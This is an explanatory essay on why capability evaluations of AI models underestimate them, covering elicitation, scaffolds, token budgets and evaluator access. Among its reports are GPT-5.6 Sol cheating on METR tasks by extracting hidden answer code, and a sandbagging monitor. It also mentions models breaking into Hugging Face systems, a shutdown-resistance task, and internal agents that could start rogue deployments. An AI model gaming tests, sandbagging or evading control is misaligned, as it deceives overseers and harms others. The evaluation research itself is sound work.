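In March 2024, METR published an attempt to measure how much such improvements add. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* compared how much OpenAI's training had improved GPT-4 with how much METR could improve it further.

The test consisted of 195 tasks in 12 groups. METR wrote some of the tasks and took others from public benchmarks. The tasks included fixing a faulty server, building a simple web service, answering hard science questions with the help of a web search, and keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. If a group had fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each one three times so that the group would not count for too little.

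METR let its agents use up to 500,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) on each task. It meant this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The agents had stopped improving by the time they reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much.

METR built six agents from GPT-4, each meant to be stronger than the one before:

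1. The base model, meaning GPT-4 after its first large training run only, in a basic scaffold. The scaffold could run Bash commands and Python code, and the prompt included a demonstration of how an agent should behave.
2. The version OpenAI released in March 2023, in the basic scaffold.
3. OpenAI's June 2023 update, in the basic scaffold.
4. The June version in a scaffold that used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
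5. The June version with added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images, along with better prompts.
6. The same agent with a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible actions. The agent produced eight options at each step and took the one with the highest score. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The base model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The June update completed 30% (±6) in the same scaffold, and METR's own additions raised that to 38% (±6). The first increase, which METR put at 26 points before rounding, was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The second increase was not statistically significant.

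METR's additions may have helped even though the gain was not statistically significant. If we treat the two results as independent, the effect was likely between about 0 and 16 points. Even 16 points is well below the increase from OpenAI's training, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the training helped more on these tasks, though the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

METR also ran an August 2023 release of Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. ReAct would have done very poorly if METR had not first changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long. A popular public tool can therefore do worse than a tester's basic agent. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make results worse by accident.

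This is evidence against the idea that the public's tools were generally ahead of the testers', though it is weaker evidence about the best public tools. METR wanted stronger agents to compare with, but several candidates needed feedback after each submitted answer, which its tasks didn't allow.

METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it had chosen tasks that seemed about right for these agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at least once. That would exaggerate the differences between agents in this range of ability. Second, it had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, which could probably have done better than 5%. This second reason is serious because better examples alone raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith from 8% to 44%. Better prompting of the base model might have produced some of the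 26-point gain credited to OpenAI's training.

There are also reasons to expect larger gains. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the tasks' total weight and cybersecurity only 2%, so the tasks did not specifically test dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 less on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it there. METR could use only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and thought full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results. It also left out many obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to train the model that chose the actions. Finally, METR had put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents, so it may have overstated the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which would make the gains from elicitation look too small by comparison.

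METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to increase a model's abilities dramatically once a developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain", and the extra 8 points are only what one team gained with modest effort and a limited set of techniques.

### ARC's forecast

Far more people have used GPT-4 than took part in METR's experiment. When ARC's team tested the model before release, it forecast how quickly the public would surpass the team's own elicitation or find abilities the team had thought the model lacked. Barnes told Filan that the outcome was at the low end of its forecast, as the team had expected more cases in which somebody discovered a technique that suddenly let the model do something new.

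Barnes said in the interview that there had been "pretty large gains" in GPT-4's performance, but she attributed them mainly to OpenAI's continued post-training, not to anyone finding a single clever prompt. Her account agrees with METR's experiment, although the two are not entirely independent, since she led METR.

The forecast deserves some weight because ARC had a reason to expect the opposite and the team made its prediction before it knew the outcome. It would deserve more if Barnes had given numbers. An outcome at the low end of a range is still within it, and nobody else can judge how large the surprise was without seeing the forecasts.

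Harmful discoveries are also less likely to become public. People who find a better way to write software tend to publish or sell it, but someone who finds a better way to run a phishing campaign has good reason to keep it secret. And few users were trying to make GPT-4 copy itself to new servers. A year without striking public discoveries is therefore better evidence about ordinary coding and office work than about the tasks ARC was worried about.

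Barnes had not completely ruled out that the right tricks would make GPT-4, or a slightly more advanced model, far more capable than anyone thought. Models seemed superhuman to her in a number of ways, and she suspected that people were using only a small part of their ability. Each failed attempt to make a model much more useful was some evidence against this, but she knew of no systematic way to be confident about it.

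She said one result would reassure her more. Testers could collect examples of decisions that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as whether a plan is promising or whether to give up and start again, and fine-tune a model on them. If the model still couldn't make those decisions well, it probably couldn't do the task. But she said that in most cases, a model given a reasonably large set of examples ends up doing about as well as people.

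### Were users the main source of the gap?

Users probably found little in GPT-4 that testers had missed. Auto-GPT and the browsing tools mostly made available what ARC had already simulated. Of the measured changes, OpenAI's training had the largest effect, both in METR's experiment and in the 2023 tests, where the released model completed three extra tasks. This weakens the strong form of the argument, that the number of users alone makes a large gap between what testers and users find nearly certain. The evidence gives much better support to the premise that the model itself changes after the test.

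The 26 points in METR's experiment, however, measure the difference between the base model and the June 2023 update, not how far ARC's original test fell short. OpenAI did part of the training between those two versions before it released GPT-4, and ARC tested early versions from partway through that training. Part of the gap may therefore have existed before the public used GPT-4, simply because the testers had an unfinished model. METR concluded that developers should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before anyone evaluates it.

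If the developer's own training causes most of the gap, the developer can do more about it. OpenAI knows when it is about to release an update and can repeat the tests first, but it gets no such warning when a stranger finds a new prompt. A safety margin would then mainly have to cover the training between evaluations, with a smaller allowance for what users discover on their own.

That reasoning depends on outsiders having only limited access to the model. Someone who steals the weights can train the model further without the developer's knowledge, and METR gave this as a case where malicious or reckless people could produce the gains themselves. The result for GPT-4 would be much less reassuring if its weights had been public.

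GPT-3 is a better warning than GPT-4 of how much users can find that testers missed. It was a new kind of model that nobody yet knew how to prompt, and a simple change in prompting method made a very large difference. By the time GPT-4 arrived, testers knew about that change and had built it into their scaffolds. Part of the reason users found few surprises in GPT-4 may be that it was similar to GPT-3, which people had already been exploring for almost three years. Evaluators could not count on that familiarity with a model that worked in a new way, such as one trained to reason at length before it answers.

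## How much do method and budget change what newer models can do?

With newer models, changing the method or budget has sometimes more than doubled a score and sometimes made no measurable difference. In METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4, better scaffolding produced only a modest gain, but the experiment covered one model and one token limit. Developers have since released models that reason at length and can work for hours, and several groups have kept such a model fixed (or nearly so) while changing its scaffold or its *inference compute*. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and testers usually measure it in tokens or dollars.

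### Puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A solver can write the rule as a program and check whether it reproduces the example pairs.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, used this check to reach 50% on the public test set with GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes his method. The model wrote around 8,000 programs for each puzzle, and he chose among them by how well they did on the examples. He also improved the prompts, found better ways to write the grids as text, and had the model revise some of its programs. These changes added substantially to what 8,000 plain samples would have achieved. Getting to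 50% took him about six days. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how another user built on his work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* explains why this kind of search improves results. As long as an external check can identify a right answer, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

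In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher. GPT-5.2, the system's main model, scored 52.9% by itself at its highest reasoning setting. The system scored 20 points higher but cost about 20 times as much per puzzle ($38.99, compared with $1.90 for the model alone).

The system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) collects up to 29 candidate answers, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture of it, and some from programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and pick two answers to submit, since the benchmark allows two guesses. On the public puzzles, where Land could inspect the results, this selection step solved seven more of the 167 test cases than submitting the most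 common answers would have.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 alone isn't quite fair, because seven of the 29 candidates came from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the 20 points may be due to mixing models. The cost is also uncertain, because failed requests to OpenAI's servers probably inflated it. The same system cost about half as much on the public puzzles, where it scored 76%.

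Land's system produced at least one correct candidate for 86% of the public test cases but solved only 77%, because it didn't always select a correct one. In several of the cases it lost this way, the test grid introduced something the examples didn't settle, and the judges chose the more popular interpretation.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes almost entirely from the harness, the benchmark's name for the scaffold.

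ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary.

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, but the gap was nearly as wide when both harnesses used the maximum setting. At that setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. At the maximum setting, the whole test also cost less in the Provider Adapter, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

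OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

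OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI also uses the two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so ordinary users of those products were already getting more from the model than the benchmark measured.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies, because the conditions are the same for every model. It also holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of its own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%.

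The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a safety test of what users could do with Astra, since users can have those features too. A common minimal scaffold is good for ranking models, but it is a poor way to find out the most that any one of them can do.

### Unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how results change when a tester pays for more and longer attempts. In August 2026, 652 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 of them, which Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a computer can check the result.

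Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results on 68 problems. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

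| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so repeating the official attempt without a higher spending limit would probably not have found them. The changes in setup may also have helped. Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, even with the extra money.

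The successful attempts together cost at most about $5,100, a little over 2% of the total. Nearly all the money went on failures, which the tester had to pay for because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. Discovering the capability therefore cost $220,000, but someone who already knew which problems to try could get a solution for a few hundred dollars, perhaps after a failure or two.

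Users may learn which problems to try from someone else's success. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, people tried some of them on models that were already public. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If they did so without finding the published proof, they already had the capability before the announcement, and nobody had asked the right question.

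Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That total counts solutions by anyone using any method, so it is weak evidence of how far Epoch had underestimated Astra.

### Token budgets on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that success on cybersecurity tasks rises steadily with the token limit. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million.

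AISI also expresses the effect as a *time horizon*, which here means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best current models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The same increase raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Raising the token limit 20-fold thus let models do tasks six or seven times as long.

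Longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and estimated that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. A fixed token limit will cut off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety.

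AISI's longest test of this kind is a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier comparison of seven models, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising it required no particular skill from the person running the model. But newer models made a bigger difference than more tokens. With a limit of 10 million, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

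The two effects also reinforce each other, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A tester who keeps the same limit every year may therefore underestimate models by a growing margin, even though the test seems as thorough as before.

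AISI knows that it underestimates what models can do by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold. It keeps both because, without the limit, models succeed so often on these tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, the limit makes results comparable but also too low.

### Where extra compute helps

In June 2026, AISI researchers extended this work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold. They raised the token limits, summarised long conversations, and let a model submit any number of answers within a run. Their table shows how much the gains varied by task.

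| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
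| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. More compute does help with coding, even though the gains on the coding benchmarks are small. Evaluators already give models a lot of compute on those two benchmarks, and AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual number of tokens.

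Extra compute seems to help most when the model can check its work. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it gets no such signal when it gives medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't supply the feedback, so the larger gain applies only where some outside check exists.

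Even the 9 points may be an overestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was correct, and a user would still have to pick it out. On HealthBench, repeated submissions added 14 points by this measure, but models often reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one.

They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Ten runs gained 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but only about 3 on FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. This matters for the argument from the number of users, because on a long task a thousand people who each try for a few minutes may achieve less than one person who pays for a very long run.

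### When a better scaffold adds little

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over a tester's scaffold, though both companies have put a lot of work into these coding agents. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the agent acts.

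METR recalculated the results many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary measurement barely changed.

One reason may be that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. A person watching would probably have told it to try something else. METR's result is therefore good evidence about agents working alone, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person can do with them. METR also thought minor changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might improve their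 performance moderately.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports something similar for other coding scaffolds. Switching scaffolds while keeping the same model changed the share of tasks solved by 0 to 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. This would mostly just add cost if the budget were generous, but under a tight limit a wasteful scaffold could make a capable model appear unable to do the tasks.

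*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), an independent researcher's study of five models in three scaffolds, found larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

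The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. More importantly, METR compared scaffolds that competent people had chosen or refined for the job, while Starace measured the gap between the best and worst of three. The bigger risk for an evaluator is probably that its own scaffold lacks something the model needs, rather than that users will find a brilliant one.

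ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation. The Standard harness removed reasoning that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on, and restoring it produced a huge gain. Once a scaffold has no such defect, further refinement seems to add much less, at least for coding and general agent tasks. Land's system, the main exception, had the advantages of a very large budget per puzzle and a way of comparing candidate answers.

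A test is therefore most likely to greatly underestimate a model when the task is long and the model can check its progress, but the tester's token limit ends the run early. Many cyber tasks fit that description. The gap should be smaller for short questions whose answers are hard to check, and for tasks on which the tester has already raised the token limit until the score stopped rising. None of the large gains in these comparisons depended on millions of people. Greenblatt worked for six days, OpenAI changed two settings, and AISI let the models run for longer.

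### Falling prices

A tester has to work at the prices of the day, but people may go on using the model for years. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, budgets that were once prohibitive come within reach of more people. It doesn't put a rate on this, but the arithmetic is simple. If a result costs C today, a user can afford B, and prices fall by a factor of f each year, the user has to wait

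t = log(C/B) / log(f) years.

The most expensive of the Erdős solutions cost $1,384. If prices halve every year, a user with $300 can afford it after 2.2 years. If they fall tenfold every year, the wait is about eight months. The rise from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in AISI's cyber tests is a factor of 20, which takes 4.3 years at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. (Both rates are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

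Better methods have the same effect as a price cut. OpenAI's two settings reduced the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol needed by a factor of six, while the price per token stayed the same. A new model can lower the cost of a given result even further. On the February 2026 ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Land reproduces, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 at its second-highest setting scored 43.3% at $1.39, about a 55th of the cost.

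For a model that has already passed its tests, the relevant changes are cuts in its own price and better ways of using it. A cheaper new model doesn't change what the old one can do, and should get its own tests.

Falling prices also do more to widen access to a capability than to raise the most that anyone can achieve. A government or a large criminal group could have paid $220,000 on the day of release. So a developer worried about well-funded attackers can't assume they will wait for prices to fall, and one worried about ordinary users should test with as much computation as those users will be able to afford later, which may be many times what they can afford at release.

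### Old models and weak elicitation in academic papers

Academic researchers also test models, usually after release, and many of their results understate what AI systems can do for reasons that have little to do with how many people use them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They placed the models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

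The median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, or 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10-point figure depends on estimated test dates, because fewer than a fifth of the papers with full text available gave them. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.5 points, so the problem looks real but its size is uncertain.

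Many papers also leave out the settings that this section has shown to matter. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

Small losses from the choices made in setting up a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine choices, such as the model's tier, tools and scaffold, that each preserve 90% of what the best option would achieve. If the losses are independent, the test captures 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the model's potential performance. In practice they aren't independent, since a better choice in one place can make up for a worse one elsewhere. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' negative findings would hold for a current model with its reasoning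 switched on.

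## What do outside evaluators lack that users and developers have?

An outside evaluator usually gets days or weeks with a model that its developer has used for longer and the public may use for years. The evaluator may also receive an unfinished version, run short of computation, or be unable to run realistic tests legally. Any of these limits can make a model appear less capable than it is. Developers could remove some of them by granting better access, but a small team would still have far fewer people than the public and couldn't use methods that nobody has invented yet.

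### Days of access

METR's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 models show how much a few days can matter. METR couldn't confidently set an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities, and readers discussing the result online said METR had had ten days of access. A METR employee later wrote that only a few days of human work on the scaffold had substantially improved the results. The employee added that outsiders' scaffolds, such as AIDE, had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after release, but that better scaffolding had produced nothing groundbreaking.

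Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 runs, and 70% of the 60 failures are spurious, as METR judged for the full o1. If a little work fixes half of those 42 spurious failures, and all 21 repaired runs then succeed, the score rises to 61%. A tester whose access ended before the repairs would report 40%.

METR's guide to testing autonomous abilities suggests that a small, experienced team could hopefully reach a reasonable level of elicitation within a month. Much of that time goes on finding and correcting the model's failures. In its 2024 test of GPT-4o, for example, METR classified 152 failed runs by the kind of mistake that caused them. The guide warns that testers can also overestimate a model this way, if they wrongly call a failure spurious.

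Few outside evaluators get a month with a model. In April 2025, METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected more effort to bring out higher performance, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. By July 2026, some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The developer's own staff can start much earlier. In one forecast, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release.

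### Unfinished models and hidden reasoning

Evaluators also lose time when the model changes during testing. METR published a timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during training) on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR that the second one was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR could begin collecting its main results only after this warning, when more than half of the two-week evaluation had passed, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

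An early checkpoint may score lower because it has missed some training, and a bug can hide an ability completely. In this case the effect may have been small. METR gave the early and final versions two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and both versions failed every attempt. But projects that hard would not reveal a moderate difference.

Developers can also read a model's full reasoning, which outsiders often can't. Without it, a tester may not be able to tell whether a model misunderstood a tool, ran out of ideas, or deliberately did worse than it could (*sandbagged*). OpenAI let METR see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, and METR examined 81 transcripts, some by hand and some with another model as a monitor. The monitor flagged seven for signs of sandbagging, all of them false alarms. It had caught 79% of the sandbagging in an earlier set of artificial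 examples.

This evidence is fairly weak, as METR acknowledged. Only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. If the monitor would catch 79% of real cases too, then finding none in 31 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about

3 / (31 × 0.79) = 12%

on the share of such runs with sandbagging in their reasoning.

METR filled some of the gaps by asking OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A similar checklist for GPT-5 had increased METR's confidence in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such answers can tell a tester what the developer knows, but they don't cover techniques that the developer hasn't found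 either.

METR (2026) reported in June that it had better access for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. The list doesn't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI's staff, or anyone who stole the model's weights, could use fine-tuning to remove bad habits that an outside tester without fine-tuning access would have to accept.

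### Money, expertise and the law

Long tests use a lot of computation. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and the main results included 385 runs on its longer tasks. If every run had used the full allowance, the total would have been 12.3 billion tokens, or about 1.2 million a minute for a week. Most runs probably needed far less, since extra tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly. But Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. They then have to run fewer attempts or stop them earlier, and either can lower the best result they see.

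Evaluators may also lack the expertise to recognise when a model has nearly succeeded. If it proposes a laboratory procedure with one wrong step, a biologist may be able to correct the step and carry on, while a software engineer may see only a failure. Developers bring in specialists for some subjects. SecureBio, which tests models on biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's question sets. It also performed strongly on practical, multi-step tasks, but those results were less conclusive. A week with specialists is therefore enough to measure what a model knows, but perhaps not what it can do with that knowledge. The public also includes experts in fields for which nobody has arranged a test.

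The most realistic cyber test would be an attack on a real target, which a tester can't legally make without the owner's permission. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which a criminal could have it do without asking anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. That gives evaluators a strong reason to seal off their tests, but a sealed test can leave out tools and information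 that an attacker would have.

### Where the test runs out of tasks

More time and better access do not help if the test has too few hard tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon by running it on tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. To estimate h reliably, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including many that the model usually fails.

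Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite take 16 hours or longer. A model with a 55% success rate on such tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing all five, so even a perfect result on them would be weak evidence that a model could do much longer work. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to create because METR measures most task lengths by having contractors complete the tasks.

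The problem was already visible in November 2025. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done on it. The result was about 10 hours, or 15.6 hours after removing seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR used these figures as a rough guide to the longest horizon its suite could measure. In the same report, it argued that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, a limit higher than either figure, and that 20 hours was still too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR also said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend from a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computation.

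By June 2026, METR's horizon measurement had become largely unreliable, partly because of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

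| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR, an outside evaluator, therefore relied partly on the developer's own measurements, even though it had better access than in earlier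 tests.

### Access by permission

METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, and 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models whose weights anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can decline to supply the next model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence.

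METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such terms more likely lead evaluators to accept a short evaluation period or an early checkpoint, because otherwise they would get no access before release. They don't show that METR's figures were biased.

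Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions could train on them, even by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that uses secure computation, which calculates a result without revealing the private inputs. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. The secure computation took just over a minute, so this obstacle may be fairly easy to remove.

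### Evaluators inside the companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, along with private information about how the companies used them. This was much broader than a pre-release test of one model. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its access let it state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

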